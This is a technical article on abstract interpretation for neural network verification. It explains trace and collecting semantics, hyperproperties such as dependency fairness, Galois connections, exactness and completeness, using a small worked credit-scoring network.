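# Abstract interpretation for neural networks: deriving a semantics that keeps only what a property needs

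## Neural networks as programs and properties as sets of behaviours

Abstract interpretation, introduced by Patrick and Radhia Cousot in 1977, is a mathematical theory for approximating what computer programs do. A program usually has far too many possible runs to try them all, so an analyser built on the theory computes with a simplified description that covers every run. Whatever the analyser proves about the description also holds for the program. Makers of aviation, space and nuclear software use such analysers, and researchers have applied the theory to neural networks since about 2018. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call abstract interpretation the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently.

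A full description of a network's behaviour contains much more than is needed to answer any one question. Someone who asks whether a credit-scoring network gives two applicants different answers because of their age does not need the values inside the network. Abstract interpretation can discard such detail in stages, with a proof at each stage that the answer is preserved. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019; final version 2020) gives the leading example, a derivation for fairness. It treats the network as a program, the program's behaviour as a set, and the property to prove as another set.

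### The network as a program

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the values of the units in the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual activation for hidden units is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces a negative sum by 0 and leaves any other sum alone. For unit j of layer i this gives

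x(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ w(i, j, k) · x(i−1, k) + b(i, j) ).

A classifier's output layer has one unit per class and no ReLU, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed.

Urban and colleagues illustrate their method on a small made-up network for credit approval. It has two inputs, the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two hidden layers of two units each follow, and then two outputs, one for denial and one for approval. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides, writes the same network out as a program. With more readable names it is this:

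```
x11 = -0.31*amount + 0.99*age - 0.63
x12 = -1.25*amount - 0.64*age + 1.88
if x11 < 0: x11 = 0
if x12 < 0: x12 = 0

x21 = 0.40*x11 + 1.21*x12
x22 = 0.64*x11 + 0.69*x12 - 0.39
if x21 < 0: x21 = 0
if x22 < 0: x22 = 0

deny    = 0.26*x21 + 0.33*x22 + 0.45
approve = 1.42*x21 + 0.40*x22 - 0.45
if approve < deny: return "denied"
else:              return "approved"
```

The program consists of assignments and if-tests, with no loops, and this is true of networks quite generally. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a network as a directed acyclic graph of operations, and notes that even recurrent networks, which seem to loop, unroll into an acyclic graph whose length matches that of the input. Every run therefore ends after a number of steps known in advance, so termination, a classical problem in program analysis, is not a concern. Networks are hard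 to analyse because their inputs form a continuum, which testing cannot exhaust, and because they branch. Each ReLU test has two branches, so the four hidden units above allow up to 2⁴ = 16 paths, and n hidden units allow up to 2ⁿ.

### Traces and the trace semantics

A *state* of the program assigns a value to each unit. The theory treats these values as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, and the difference matters when someone builds a tool. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run, from the input to the final output. Here are two traces of the credit network, with values rounded, for applicants who differ only in age.

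| Unit | Run A: amount 0.75, age 0 | Run B: amount 0.75, age 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x11 | 0 (the sum was −0.86) | 0.13 |
| x12 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| x21 | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| x22 | 0.26 | 0 (the sum was −0.10) |
| deny | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| approve | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| class | approved | denied |

A *semantics* is a mathematical description of everything a program does when it runs. The *trace semantics* of a network M, written ⟦M⟧, is the set of all its traces:

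⟦M⟧ = { s₀ s₁ … sₙ | s₀ is an input state, each step of the program leads from one state to the next, and sₙ is a final state }.

A network of this kind is deterministic, so ⟦M⟧ contains exactly one trace for each input, and infinitely many in total. For a trace t, t₀ usually denotes the first state and t_ω the last.

### Why a property is a set

Mathematicians identify a property with the set of things that have it, so "even" is the set of even numbers. For programs, those things can be single runs or whole systems. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, worked out this distinction for computer security. A *trace property* P is a set of traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it when T ⊆ P, meaning that every run is individually acceptable. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it when T ∈ H, meaning that its runs are acceptable taken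 together. In one of their examples, requiring the mean response time in each run to be below one second is a trace property. Requiring the mean over all runs to be below one second is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Local robustness is a trace property. It requires that the class does not change for any input within a given distance ε of one chosen input x. Run the network once on x, call the resulting class c, and the property becomes

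R = { t | if t₀ lies within ε of x, then t_ω has class c }.

Albarghouthi specifies robustness with two calls to the network, one on the varying input and one on the fixed input, and requires the two classes to agree. The fixed input never varies, so its class is a constant. One can therefore tell whether any single trace breaks R without looking at another, although the specification appears to compare two runs. If the class is left open, the property becomes "stable around x, in whatever class", which is a property of whole networks that no single set of acceptable traces captures.

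Dependency fairness compares pairs. It requires that changing only the sensitive inputs, such as age, never changes the class:

F = { T | for all t and t′ in T: if t₀ and t′₀ agree on every non-sensitive input, then t_ω and t′_ω have the same class }.

Urban and colleagues call this causal fairness and define it as the sensitive inputs being "unused", following a general definition of input use from 2018. Runs A and B together violate it, and we can use them to prove that no trace property is equivalent to it. Suppose there were a set of traces P such that any set of traces T is fair exactly when T ⊆ P. The sets {A} and {B} are each fair, since neither contains an offending pair, so P contains both A and B. Then {A, B} ⊆ P, which contradicts the fact that {A, B} is unfair. Neither decision is wrong by itself, since a network could approve everyone who asks for 0.75, or deny them all, and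 be fair either way.

At a requested amount of 0.5, the credit network approves applicants of all ages, so age has no influence there. According to Urban and colleagues, the bias begins at an amount of about 0.54.

Sets of sets can express both kinds of property. Clarkson and Schneider show that each trace property P has exactly one hyperproperty that the same systems satisfy, namely the set of all subsets of P. A theory of hyperproperties therefore covers both robustness and fairness.

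### The collecting semantics

Once properties are sets, one property is stronger than another when it is the smaller set, since fewer systems have it. The strongest property that M has is the set whose only member is ⟦M⟧. This is the *collecting semantics* of M, {⟦M⟧}. To see that it is the strongest, take any property P that M has. Then ⟦M⟧ is a member of P, and so {⟦M⟧} is a subset of P. The argument also runs backwards, which gives the test on which everything else rests, and which Cousot (2007) states for systems in general:

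M has property P ⇔ ⟦M⟧ ∈ P ⇔ {⟦M⟧} ⊆ P.

Wrapping ⟦M⟧ in braces puts the network and the property in the same collection, ordered by ⊆, so that abstraction, which maps ordered collections to simpler ones, can work on them. Robustness can be stated without the braces, because {⟦M⟧} is included in the set of all subsets of R exactly when ⟦M⟧ ⊆ R, but fairness needs them. Cousot and Wang (2024) stress in *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* that a program satisfies a hyperproperty only if its exact semantics is a member of it, so a general proof method has to describe the program's behaviour exactly. Much of their paper looks for abstractions that relax this requirement.

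In much of the literature, "collecting semantics" means something weaker. Cousot (2000) uses it in slides for the set of reachable states, those that occur in some run. *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation* uses it for the set of finite partial traces. Assaf, Naumann and colleagues (2016), in *Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow*, use it for the map from a set of traces to the set of traces that result from running a command, and coin "hypercollecting" for the version with sets of sets of traces. Cousot and Wang distinguish an "execution collecting semantics", for trace properties, from a "semantic collecting semantics", for hyperproperties.

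The difference affects which properties can be verified. With reachable states, the verification problem is to show that "reachable states ⊆ P" (Miné, 2013, *Properties*), which is enough to prove that a dangerous state never occurs. But this test examines states one at a time. In the credit network, both approval and denial are reachable, as they should be, and we can't tell from this alone whether age ever changes the decision.

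### Abstraction, soundness and false alarms

The machinery of abstraction fits on a small case, sets of whole numbers and the intervals that enclose them. The *abstraction* map α sends a set to the smallest interval around it, so α({1, 2, 5}) is the interval from 1 to 5. The *concretisation* map γ sends an interval to the set of all whole numbers in it, here {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, a lecture series, writes an interval as the pair of its ends:

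α(X) = (min X, max X), γ((a, b)) = { x | a ≤ x ≤ b }.

The ends may be infinite. Sets have the order ⊆, and for intervals I ⊑ J means that I lies inside J. The two maps form a *Galois connection*, which is to say that for every set X and every interval I,

α(X) ⊑ I exactly when X ⊆ γ(I).

Let α map a set of numbers to an interval, and let γ map an interval to the set of numbers in it. The two maps form a Galois connection if α(X) ⊆ I exactly when X ⊆ γ(I). For X = {1, 2, 5} and the interval from 0 to 6, both sides of this condition are true. For the interval from 2 to 6, both are false because 1 falls outside. Setting I = α(X) gives X ⊆ γ(α(X)), so converting a set to an interval and back may add numbers but never removes any. The condition also makes α(X) the smallest interval that covers X. Each map determines the other, and composing two Galois connections gives another, so a derivation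 can proceed in stages.

The idea also applies beyond numbers. Assaf and colleagues connect sets of runs with sets of variables. α maps a set of runs to the variables whose final value equals their initial value in every run, and γ maps a set of variables to all runs that leave those variables unchanged. A smaller set of variables is a weaker statement, so the abstract side is ordered by reverse inclusion.

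The set γ(α(X)) = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is an *over-approximation* of X because it contains every member of X, along with 3 and 4, which are not in X. The interval ends at 5 and X lies inside it, so the interval is enough to prove that all members of X are below 10. An analysis is *sound* when every property it proves on the abstract side holds on the concrete side. X also does not contain 3, but the interval does, so an analyser that has only the interval cannot prove this property and raises an alarm. This is a *false alarm*, because X has the property. An alarm from a sound analysis can therefore mean either that the property fails or that the description was too coarse to prove it.

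Over-approximating a set of traces means adding impossible runs. If the enlarged set is robust or fair, so is the real one, because removing runs cannot create a run or pair of runs that violates the property. This reasoning fails for a limit on mean response time over all runs, because impossible fast runs could lower the mean enough for a slow system to pass.

Analysing a program also requires, for each operation f, an *abstract transformer* f♯ that computes directly on intervals. It is sound when α(f(γ(I))) ⊑ f♯(I) for every interval I, so that the result covers every value f can produce from inputs in I. For a weighted sum, f♯ computes the lower bound from the low ends of the input intervals and the upper bound from the high ends, swapping the two ends wherever a weight is negative. For ReLU, it applies ReLU to both ends.

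Interval analysis can fail to prove a property that holds, as the credit network shows. The network approves the applicant with amount 0.5 and age 0.5, and the property is that the class stays the same when each input moves by up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic (now on real numbers) gives a sum between −0.42 and −0.16 for x11, which ReLU turns into 0, and a value between 0.74 and 1.13 for x12. The outputs then lie between 0.72 and 0.94 for deny and between 0.88 and 1.64 for approve. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot rule out a denial, even though approve exceeds deny by at least 0.15 everywhere in the region. The intervals don't record that both outputs rise and fall together with x12.

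### Exact, complete for an operation, complete verifier

In this field, "complete" can describe an abstraction's relation to a property, its relation to an operation, or a tool. Separate names help because the three meanings are easy to confuse.

An abstraction is *exact for a property* P when γ(α(P)) = P, so that abstracting P and coming back returns P unchanged. Urban and colleagues have this kind of losslessness in mind when they call a semantics "sound and complete" for fairness. Among whole numbers, "at most 10" is exact for intervals. "Different from 3" is not, because the smallest interval around all the numbers except 3 is the entire number line. When P is exact, one can decide it on the abstract side without any loss:

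X ⊆ P ⇔ α(X) ⊑ α(P).

The left-to-right direction holds because α preserves the order. The right-to-left direction holds because X ⊆ γ(α(X)) ⊆ γ(α(P)) = P, where only the final equality needs exactness.

The false alarm on the credit network comes from a failure of exactness. The bounds on deny and on approve are, up to rounding, the tightest possible. But "approve is at least deny" describes half of the plane of output pairs, and the smallest box around that half is the whole plane. If the program also computes the difference directly, as margin = 1.16\*x21 + 0.07\*x22 − 0.90, the same interval arithmetic puts margin between 0.15 and 0.71. The property becomes "margin is at least 0", which is an interval, and these bounds are enough to prove it.

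An abstraction is *complete for an operation* f when α∘f = α∘f∘γ∘α. For intervals, this means that widening a set to its interval before applying f does not change the final interval. Urban's 2025 lectures give the condition as α∘f = f♯∘α, for a suitable abstract transformer f♯. Adding 1 satisfies it, but taking absolute values does not. The set {−2, 3} becomes {2, 3}, whose interval is [2, 3], but widening {−2, 3} to [−2, 3] first gives [0, 3]. The definition depends only on the operation, not on the property to prove. Albarghouthi gives the example of a tiny network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, but for inputs between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1], because a box around the pairs (x, −x) does not record that the two numbers are opposites.

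A *complete verifier* is a tool that, given enough time, always answers yes or no. Albarghouthi uses "complete verification" for methods that translate the network and the property into constraints and solve them, and "approximate verification" for methods based on abstraction. According to Urban's 2024 course, complete methods raise no false alarms, but they do not scale to large models, often handle only certain architectures, and typically give no guarantee for floating-point arithmetic. Incomplete methods scale further and often cover floating-point arithmetic, but can raise false alarms. A tool whose abstraction loses precision at many layers can still approach completeness by splitting the input region and trying again wherever the result is inconclusive. ReluVal, a 2018 verifier, does this, and Urban classes it as "asymptotically complete".

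## Deriving one semantics from another, 1977 to 2002

The collecting semantics {⟦M⟧} determines the answer to every question about a network, but its one member contains a trace for each of infinitely many inputs, so an analyser has to work with something smaller. In the approach that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 and 1979, the designer chooses only a starting semantics S and an abstraction α. The best abstract semantics is then α(S), because in a Galois connection α(S) is the smallest abstract value that covers S. The designer still has to calculate α(S), or something that covers it, without computing S first. A designer could instead choose abstract values that seem to suit the problem, define a semantics on them, and prove afterwards that it is sound, but Cousot (1996) objects that choosing the values gives no guidance on what the abstract semantics should be.

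### Calculating with pairs instead of traces

*Constructive Design of a Hierarchy of Semantics of a Transition System* (Cousot, 2002) works out an abstraction that keeps only the start and end of each run, a case that matters for networks. For a trace t, let p(t) = (t₀, t_ω), and for a set X of traces, let α(X) = { p(t) | t ∈ X }.

To calculate α of the set of all complete traces, start from how complete traces arise. A final state is a complete trace by itself. Any other complete trace is one step of the program followed by a shorter complete trace. The complete finite traces therefore form the smallest set X with X = Step(X), where

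Step(X) = { s | s is final } ∪ { s t | t ∈ X and the program steps from s to t₀ }.

Now apply α to Step(X). The one-state trace s becomes the pair (s, s), and the longer trace s t becomes (s, t_ω), so

α(Step(X)) = { (s, s) | s is final } ∪ { (s, u) | the program steps from s to some s′ with (s′, u) ∈ α(X) }.

The right-hand side uses X only through α(X). Replacing α(X) with an arbitrary set of pairs Y turns it into an operation Step♯ on sets of pairs, with α(Step(X)) = Step♯(α(X)). The smallest Y with Y = Step♯(Y) is exactly the set of start-end pairs of the program. The rule for pairs follows from the rule for traces by substitution, so it needs no separate proof of soundness.

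Cousot proves this in general. If α satisfies the equation above (a form of completeness for an operation), maps the least element to the least element, and preserves limits of growing chains, then it maps the smallest concrete solution to the smallest abstract solution. Every run of a network has the same length, so one can start from the empty set and apply Step♯ once for each state in a run.

### The hierarchy

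By the 1990s computer scientists had many ways of describing what a program does. The Cousots had first developed their theory for two of them and later extended it to a third, so the designer of an analysis had to choose which description to start from. Cousot addressed this by deriving the descriptions from one another, first in an extended abstract (1997) and then in a full paper of the same title. He starts from the complete traces and applies one Galois connection after another. The table shows the main levels and what each contains for the credit network.

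| Level | What it records | For the credit network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace semantics | every state of every run | run A, with all its hidden values |
| Relational semantics | pairs of initial and final states | amount 0.75 and age 0 lead to deny 0.83 and approve 1.27 |
| Denotational semantics | a function from each initial state to its set of final states | the function sends (0.75, 0) to the set {(0.83, 1.27)} |
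| Weakest preconditions | for each condition on final states, the initial states that guarantee it | "approve is at least deny" goes to the set of all approved applicants |
| Hoare logic | the true statements of the form "a run that starts in P ends in Q" | if the amount is at most 0.5, approve is at least deny |

Edsger Dijkstra introduced weakest preconditions. Cousot (2024) recalls in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* that Radhia Cousot saw Dijkstra present an early form of them at a summer school in 1973.

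For a network, only the step from traces to pairs loses information. A function from inputs to sets of outputs is another way of writing a set of pairs, and weakest preconditions contain the same information. A run from s can end in u exactly when s is not in the weakest precondition of "any final state except u".

Programs with loops can have runs that never end. Cousot's hierarchy has one version that marks these runs with a special symbol, one that leaves them out, and one that treats a program that might not stop as if it might do anything. Every run of a feed-forward network ends, so these versions coincide. For networks, Urban's 2025 lectures use a different branch, which goes from complete traces to partial traces to reachable states.

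The levels form a hierarchy because Galois connections compose. Let α₁ and γ₁ connect a concrete collection with an intermediate one, and let α₂ and γ₂ connect the intermediate one with an abstract one. For every concrete x and abstract z,

α₂(α₁(x)) ⊑ z ⇔ α₁(x) ⊑ γ₂(z) ⇔ x ⊑ γ₁(γ₂(z)).

The first equivalence is the defining condition of the connection (α₂, γ₂), and the second is that of (α₁, γ₁), so α₂∘α₁ and γ₁∘γ₂ form a Galois connection. A designer can therefore add a finer level above the starting point or a coarser one below it, and the existing soundness proofs remain valid.

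To compare two levels, Cousot uses the map γ∘α, which shows what an abstraction blurs. It has three properties:

- It never removes anything, since S ⊆ γ(α(S)).
- It preserves order, because α and γ both do.
- Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, because α(γ(α(S))) = α(S).

For the last property, S ⊆ γ(α(S)) gives α(S) ⊑ α(γ(α(S))), since α preserves order. Applying the defining condition to γ(α(S)) ⊆ γ(α(S)) gives α(γ(α(S))) ⊑ α(S), so α(S) and α(γ(α(S))) are equal. Mathematicians call a map with these properties a *closure*. Two abstractions with the same closure lose the same detail, even if their notation differs, and Cousot orders the semantics by their closures.

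An example from the 1997 paper shows a closure adding a run. The original set contains every run that repeats a state a any number of times and then stops in a state b. The only single steps in these runs are "a to a" and "a to b". The closure contains all the complete runs that can be built from these steps, which are the original runs and the run that stays in a forever. "Every run reaches b" is therefore true of the original set but false of its closure.

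### The simplest useful abstraction

Cousot suggests that each class of properties should have a natural choice of semantics in the hierarchy. Finding it requires knowing when an abstraction preserves a given property, which is easiest to determine for abstractions that discard information by applying the same function to each member of a set.

Pick any function h that discards detail. For a set S of objects and a set A of possible values of h, define

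α(S) = { h(T) | T ∈ S }, γ(A) = { T | h(T) ∈ A }.

These maps form a Galois connection for the order ⊆ on both sides:

α(S) ⊆ A ⇔ h(T) ∈ A for every T in S ⇔ every T in S lies in γ(A) ⇔ S ⊆ γ(A).

Cousot calls this the elementwise set abstraction. A classical example is the rule of signs, where h replaces a number with its sign. The objects T can also be traces, as with the function p above, or whole sets of traces, for properties such as fairness. The abstraction of the collecting semantics {⟦M⟧} is then {h(⟦M⟧)}.

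The closure γ(α(S)) adds to S every T such that h(T) = h(T′) for some T′ in S.

### When the abstract test gives the right answer

The concrete test for a property P is S ⊆ P. The obvious abstract test is α(S) ⊆ α(P). In any Galois connection, the defining condition with α(P) as the abstract value gives

α(S) ⊆ α(P) ⇔ S ⊆ γ(α(P)).

The abstract test for P is therefore a concrete test for γ(α(P)), a property that may be weaker than P. If γ(α(P)) = P, the two tests agree for every S. Conversely, suppose the two tests agree for every S. The set S = γ(α(P)) passes the abstract test, so it must also pass the concrete one, which means γ(α(P)) ⊆ P. The opposite inclusion always holds, so γ(α(P)) = P. The two tests therefore agree for every S if and only if the abstraction is exact for P.

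An analyser only needs the test for sets S with a single member, {⟦M⟧}, but the condition is just as strong if that member can be any set of traces. If T is in γ(α(P)) but not in P, then {T} passes the abstract test and fails the concrete one. This mismatch is harmless only if no network has T as its trace semantics.

For the elementwise abstraction, the condition means that if h(T) = h(T′), then either both T and T′ have property P or neither does.

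Let h forget the intermediate states of a network's runs:

h(T) = { (input values of t, output values of t) | t ∈ T }.

The credit program still holds x11 and the other hidden values in memory when it stops, so h has to drop them from the last state as well. Even so, h(T) determines whether T satisfies dependency fairness, because the definition compares the inputs and the classes of two runs, and the class follows from the output values.

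A limit on the size of intermediate values does not survive. Suppose that the network has to run on a chip that can only represent numbers between −4 and 4, and let P say that no value in any run leaves this range. The credit network has this property, since its hidden sums stay between −0.94 and about 2.4 and its outputs below 3.5. Now multiply the weights and the bias that produce x12 by 10, and divide by 10 the weights that later multiply x12:

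```
x12 = -12.5*amount - 6.4*age + 18.8
x21 = 0.40*x11 + 0.121*x12
x22 = 0.64*x11 + 0.069*x12 - 0.39
```

Because ReLU(10s) = 10·ReLU(s), the factors cancel and the outputs are unchanged for every applicant. So h gives the same set of pairs for both networks. But for an amount of 0 and an age of 0, x12 is now 18.8, far outside the range.

The abstract test accepts the rescaled network because it has the same input-output pairs as the original, and α(P) contains that set of pairs. This error is worse than a false alarm, because the test certifies a network that lacks the property. When P is inexact, the designer has to replace α(P) with a smaller set that contains a value of h only if *every* T with that value has the property. Passing this stricter test proves P, but some sets that have P fail it, so false alarms return. In the example, every network fails because any set of input-output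 pairs is compatible with huge intermediate values.

### Chains of abstractions

A derivation in several steps has to preserve the property at each step. For two steps, the closure of the composition is γ₁∘γ₂∘α₂∘α₁, and

P ⊆ γ₁(α₁(P)) ⊆ γ₁(γ₂(α₂(α₁(P)))).

If the whole chain is exact for P, the two ends are equal, and so the middle equals P as well. The first abstraction must therefore be exact for P, and no later step can repair a loss. The second has to be exact for α₁(P), the property as it looks after the first step:

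γ₂(α₂(α₁(P))) = α₁(P).

These two conditions together are always sufficient. The second is also necessary when every intermediate value is α₁ of something, which a designer can ensure by dropping the values that are not.

For elementwise abstractions, the chain applies h₁, then h₂ and so on, and membership in P must depend only on the final result. For fairness on the credit network, the first step drops the hidden values, as above, and the second replaces the two output values by the class. Runs A and B become (0.75, 0, approved) and (0.75, 1, denied). The third step drops the age, which leaves (0.75, approved) and (0.75, denied). Fairness can still be decided, because a network is unfair exactly when some amount occurs with both classes. The sensitive input is therefore not needed once the analysis has recorded which classes each amount can lead to. A fourth step that drops the amount fails,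 because it reduces both the credit network, which is unfair, and a fair network that approves every request below 0.6 and denies the rest to {approved, denied}.

A chain of abstractions that is exact for P may end with a step that over-approximates. If an analyser computes a set Y ⊇ α(S) and finds that Y ⊆ α(P), then α(S) ⊆ α(P), and exactness gives S ⊆ P. To verify fairness, Urban and colleagues first apply three abstractions to the collecting semantics and then over-approximate.

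### The yes-or-no abstraction

A chain that discards as much detail as it can while staying exact for P ends in a useless semantics. Let h(T) be "yes" if T has the property P and "no" otherwise. Membership in P depends only on h(T), so the abstraction is exact. But the abstraction of {⟦M⟧} is either {yes} or {no}, and calculating it is the verification problem that the abstraction was supposed to make easier.

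If an elementwise abstraction h is exact for P, then h(T) determines whether T has P, so h discards no more than the yes-or-no answer does. Every exact h therefore lies between the identity, which discards nothing, and that answer.

Urban and colleagues describe their semantics for fairness as containing "only and exactly the information needed" to reason about the property. Their semantics keeps considerably more than the yes-or-no abstraction that this phrase literally describes, including which inputs lead to which class. Its advantage over the yes-or-no answer is that an analyser can compute it from the weights, at least approximately.

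Part of the reason is that the input-output pairs of two consecutive layers can be joined to get the pairs of both layers together, as Step♯ does for single steps. Knowing only whether age influences the first layer's values is not enough to determine whether it influences the output. For example, take two networks with the same second layer, which reads x11 and ignores x12. In one network age influences only x11, and in the other only x12. The recorded answer is "yes" for both first layers, but age reaches the output only in the network where it influences x11.

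In the lecture course *Program Semantics*, Miné has the designer first choose a semantics that expresses the properties exactly, even if no machine can compute it, and then choose computable abstractions suited to the kind of program being analysed. For programs in general, some loss of precision is unavoidable. According to the overview *Abstract Interpretation*, undecidability rules out a tool that is sound, always terminates and never raises a false alarm. For a ReLU network with rational weights, the obstacle is computation time. A tool could in principle examine every path, each of which computes a linear function, but there can be up to 2ⁿ paths.

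### When a collecting semantics is a good starting point

A chain also needs a suitable starting semantics. Cousot and Cousot (1992) observe that the collecting semantics usually defines the class of properties that an analysis studies. *On collecting semantics for program analysis* (Amato, Meo and Scozzari, 2020) makes this precise for simple functional programs, modeled as functions from a set D to itself, where D includes a symbol ⊥ for a computation that never ends. The paper calls a collecting semantics *adequate* for a family of abstractions when, for each abstraction in the family, exactly one Galois connection from the collecting semantics to that abstraction reproduces its results.

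They compare three common collecting semantics and determine for each the largest family of abstractions for which it is adequate.

| What the semantics records | Adequate exactly when | Example properties covered | Example properties not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| the set {f} | the abstract results have least upper bounds | all those in the rows below | none of those in the rows below |
| for sets of inputs, their sets of outputs, kept separate | the property is "set-mixable" | f is constant; f is bounded | f is monotone; f(f(x)) = x for all x |
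| for each input, the possible outputs | the property is "mixable" | f always terminates; f(⊥) = ⊥ | f is constant; f is monotone |

A function g is a *mix* of a set G of functions if, at each input, g agrees with some member of G. A property is *mixable* if any mix of functions with the property also has it. Equivalently, the property can be checked one input at a time. Constancy is not mixable, because a mix of the function that is always 0 and the function that is always 1 can return 0 for some inputs and 1 for others.

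Mixability is the exactness condition in another form. Let α send a set of functions G to the map x ↦ { f(x) | f ∈ G }, which gives the possible outputs for each input, and let γ send a map φ to the set of all functions f with f(x) ∈ φ(x) for every x. Then γ(α(G)) consists of all mixes of G, so a property P satisfies γ(α(P)) = P exactly when it contains all its mixes. Unlike an elementwise abstraction, α merges the members of G into a single map, which loses the links between outputs for different inputs.

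Fairness fails in the same way, because each of the credit network's decisions matches either "approve everyone" or "deny everyone", and both of those policies are fair. So a semantics that lists the possible classes for each applicant cannot express fairness, though it can express local robustness.

The middle row of the table is enough for fairness. Call g a *set-mix* of G if, for every set X of inputs, some f in G produces on X every output that g produces on X. If g is unfair, it gives different classes to two applicants who differ only in age. Let X be those two applicants. A fair f gives both the same class, so its outputs on X cannot include both of g's. So no unfair classifier is a set-mix of fair ones.

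The per-input semantics fails even though it records enough to tell whether a single known function is constant. An analyser usually has only an over-approximation, so it needs an abstract value that stands for "constant". The only per-input description that covers all constant functions allows every output at every input, so it covers all functions. Amato and colleagues therefore require that a result be recoverable and also that every verification question about the abstraction translate into an equivalent question about the collecting semantics.

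Adequacy alone does not exclude the yes-or-no abstraction. Amato and colleagues' domain for the property f(⊥) = ⊥ has only two values, "holds" and "unknown", and it is adequate for a family that contains no other domain. They acknowledge that a family can be so small that its best starting point is too abstract to deserve the name "collecting semantics". They therefore suggest requiring a collecting semantics to determine the program's standard semantics. The set {⟦M⟧} meets this requirement, because ⟦M⟧ is its only member.

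## When computing layer by layer loses nothing, 1979 to 2025

An abstract semantics that is exact for fairness can still be infinite, with an entry for every possible input. An analyser therefore passes boxes or other shapes through the network one layer at a time, and each layer can add impossible values to the shape. A layer f adds none if the domain is complete for it, that is, if α∘f = α∘f∘γ∘α. This condition goes back to *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979).

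### No algorithm repairs an incomplete domain

The condition contains α, γ and f but no abstract transformer, although one might expect precision to depend on how cleverly someone programs the analyser. To see why it doesn't, suppose that some transformer f♯ loses nothing, so that α(f(Y)) = f♯(α(Y)) for every set Y. The sets X and γ(α(X)) have the same abstraction, so f♯ returns the same result for both:

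α(f(X)) = f♯(α(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))).

The *best transformer* for f is α∘f∘γ, because every other sound transformer returns a result at least as large. If α∘f∘γ loses nothing, the abstraction is *complete* for f. Otherwise, every sound transformer for f loses something on some input.

Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, developed this view of completeness as a property of domains in 1997. With Francesca Scozzari they showed in 2000 how to change a domain as little as possible to make it complete, either by adding shapes or by removing them. Their construction relies on preimages. Call a set E *expressible* if γ(α(E)) = E, which is the earlier condition for an abstraction to be exact for E. Then, for a function f applied to each member of a set:

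A domain is complete for f exactly when the preimage f⁻¹(E) of every expressible set E is expressible.

First assume that all these preimages are expressible. Take any X and let E = γ(α(f(X))). Since f⁻¹(E) is expressible and contains X, it also contains the enlarged set γ(α(X)). So f sends the enlarged set into E, and enlarging X does not change the abstract result. Conversely, assume completeness and let Y = f⁻¹(E) for an expressible E. By completeness, f sends γ(α(Y)) into γ(α(f(Y))), which lies inside E. Hence γ(α(Y)) is contained in Y, so Y is expressible.

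This test shows which parts of a network boxes handle without loss. The numbers whose ReLU lies between a and b form the interval [a, b] if a is positive, and the interval from −∞ to b if a ≤ 0 ≤ b, so boxes are complete for a layer of ReLUs. For a weighted sum with two non-zero weights, the preimage of an interval is a slanted strip of the plane, which is not a box. Boxes are therefore complete for a layer of weighted sums only if each unit has at most one non-zero weight, and a network built from such layers cannot combine two inputs.

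Addition is the smallest example. The coordinates of both points in {(0, 1), (1, 0)} add up to 1. The box around these points also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose coordinates add up to 0 and 2, so box analysis returns [0, 2].

Adding all strips a ≤ x + y ≤ b and their intersections with boxes makes the domain complete for x + y. The refined domain encloses the two points in the line segment between them, so the analysis computes the sum as exactly 1. Another way to make the analysis complete is to simplify the domain for the result, keeping only intervals whose preimages are boxes. The only non-empty interval left is the whole number line, so the simplified analysis gives no information about the sum.

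Refinement takes more computation when layers follow one another. Suppose x and y first pass through ReLUs. The inputs that then produce a sum of exactly 1 form a bent line, made up of the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and a ray at each end. The refined domain now needs non-convex shapes, and earlier layers bend them further. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues describe the same effect for ordinary programs in *A Logic for Locally Complete Abstract Interpretations* (2021). No non-trivial test on a variable is complete for intervals of whole numbers, and making even the test x ≤ 0 complete requires unions of two separate intervals. They warn that a refined complete domain may come very close to the concrete one.

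In a general programming language, only trivial domains, which keep either everything or nothing, are complete for every program. In *Analyzing Program Analyses*, Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato therefore fix an abstraction and study the class of programs for which it is complete.

### Completeness for the inputs at hand

Composing the best transformers of two layers can give a coarser result than the best transformer of their composition, even when the abstract domain is complete for the whole network. The network for x + (−x) from the first section can be written as a layer that copies its input, x ↦ (x, x), followed by a layer that subtracts the second value from the first. Boxes are complete for the whole network because it computes a constant, and for the copying layer because the preimage of a box is the intersection of two intervals. But for x in [0, 1], the second layer receives the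 box [0, 1] × [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1] instead of [0, 0].

Bruni and colleagues weaken the requirement. A domain is *locally complete* for f at X if

α(f(X)) = α(f(γ(α(X)))),

where X is one particular set of inputs. Ordinary completeness demands this for every X.

Local completeness holds automatically if X is expressible, because then γ(α(X)) = X. An analysis that starts from a box of inputs therefore loses nothing in the first layer if it uses the best transformer. Losses begin later, because the values that reach the second layer rarely fill a box. In the copying network, these values lie on the diagonal of the square.

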